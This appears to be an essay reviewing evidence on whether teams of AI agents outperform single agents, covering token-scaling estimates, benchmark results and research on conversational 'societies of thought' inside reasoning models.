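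According to Clark (2026) in *Import AI 475*, the philosopher Toby Ord analysed how much computation swarms use and found that four agents needed about twice as many tokens in total as one agent to reach the same performance. Each of the four therefore used about half as many tokens as the single agent, so the group could in theory finish in about half the time.

Under Ord's rule, N agents that each use T tokens perform like one agent that uses N^λ × T tokens. If four agents that each use half as many tokens as a single agent match its performance, then 4^λ = 2 and λ = 0.5. Ord estimates overall that using ten times as many agents has the same effect as giving a single agent three to five times as many tokens, which puts λ between about 0.5 and 0.7. If this continued to hold, 10,000 agents would perform like one agent with 81 to 625 times the tokens each of them uses.

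Naam and Ord may be describing the same behaviour. Suppose a single agent's score rises by 10 points each time its tokens increase tenfold. With λ = 0.5, ten agents would gain 5 points, 100 agents 10 points and 1,000 agents 15 points. The returns would diminish steeply when measured by score, but the effect would look large when measured by equivalent computation. Some of the diminishing returns would come from extra computation in general, since a single agent also needs ten times as many tokens for each additional 10 points.

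The two draw different conclusions. According to Clark, Ord had hoped to find a lower λ, and the estimate suggests that swarms make rapid, self-reinforcing improvement in AI more likely.

Anthropic's ProgramBench results with Opus 4.8 support Naam most. The team was faster than the single agent but no more capable by the end of the runs.

The most troubling result for Naam comes from AutoScientists, where a team of agents found further improvements to a program that a single agent could not improve in a similar number of experiments. The team used more tokens and the test ran only once, so it does not prove that the single agent would never have succeeded. But if the result were repeated with equal token budgets, it would be hard to explain as a gain in speed.

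Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* also argues that parallel agents save time and help with harder tasks, partly because they can test several approaches. It cites Anthropic's 2025 research system, but that system's gain could come from the extra tokens alone. Epoch AI expects developers to stop assigning fixed roles and instead train models to create and coordinate copies of themselves as needed. If that happens, tests of prompted teams may underestimate what groups trained this way can do.

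### A conversation inside one model

A single model may get some of the benefits of a group. Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, studied the text that reasoning models write before they answer. In one example, DeepSeek-R1 had to rewrite a sentence about flinging hatred into a fire. It proposed a version, objected that "deep-seated" was not in the original, then argued with itself over the verb. DeepSeek-V3, which lacks the same reasoning training, made suggestions with little disagreement or revision.

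A judge model looked for such exchanges in the models' reasoning on 8,262 problems. When their reasoning was of similar length, DeepSeek-R1 was 35 percentage points more likely than DeepSeek-V3 to ask and answer its own questions, and 21 points more likely to shift perspective. These exchanges were more common on harder problems.

The judge estimated how many voices each text contained. In transcripts of human debates without speaker labels, its estimates closely followed the true number of speakers. But those transcripts came from several people, so the test can't show whether the voices in a model's reasoning are separate in any deeper sense or just a style of writing.

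To find out whether the conversational style affects accuracy, Kim, Lai and colleagues changed a small model's internal activity as it worked. They found a pattern associated with expressions of surprise, such as "Oh!", and strengthened it. The model had to combine given numbers to reach a target, for example by making 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4:

(30 − 25 + 3) × 4 = 32.

Accuracy on 1,024 such puzzles rose from 27.1% to 54.8%. When the researchers pushed the pattern in the opposite direction, accuracy fell to 23.8%.

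The change clearly helped, but it may not have done so by creating a conversation. The model also checked its results much more often, and a word of surprise may be enough to prompt that. Randomly chosen conversational patterns improved accuracy by only about four points more than random non-conversational ones, so most of the effect seems specific to surprise.

The best support for the idea that one model can absorb a group's benefits comes from a training experiment. Kim, Lai and colleagues trained two versions of a small Llama model on correct worked solutions to the same problems, written as dialogues for one version and monologues for the other. They then trained both further by rewarding right answers. After 150 steps, the dialogue version scored 40% and the monologue version about 18%.

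With a small Qwen model, though, dialogue gave only an early advantage over the original model, which had seen no worked solutions. The original model eventually caught up and developed similar exchanges by itself, although it was rewarded only for correct answers and formatting. Both models have about three billion weights, so larger ones may respond differently.

If strong models already argue with themselves, that could help explain why debate between copies adds so little to their answers and why teams help less as models improve. But the experiments compared single models with one another, so they don't show how much of a real team's benefit one model can get on its own.

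Anthropic's BrowseComp results for Claude Opus 5 are the hardest to reconcile with this idea. Opus 5 also reasons before it answers, yet a team of ten agents scored about three points higher than the best single agent with the same total token limit. A model's internal conversation can supply objections and alternatives, but it can't run ten searches at once.
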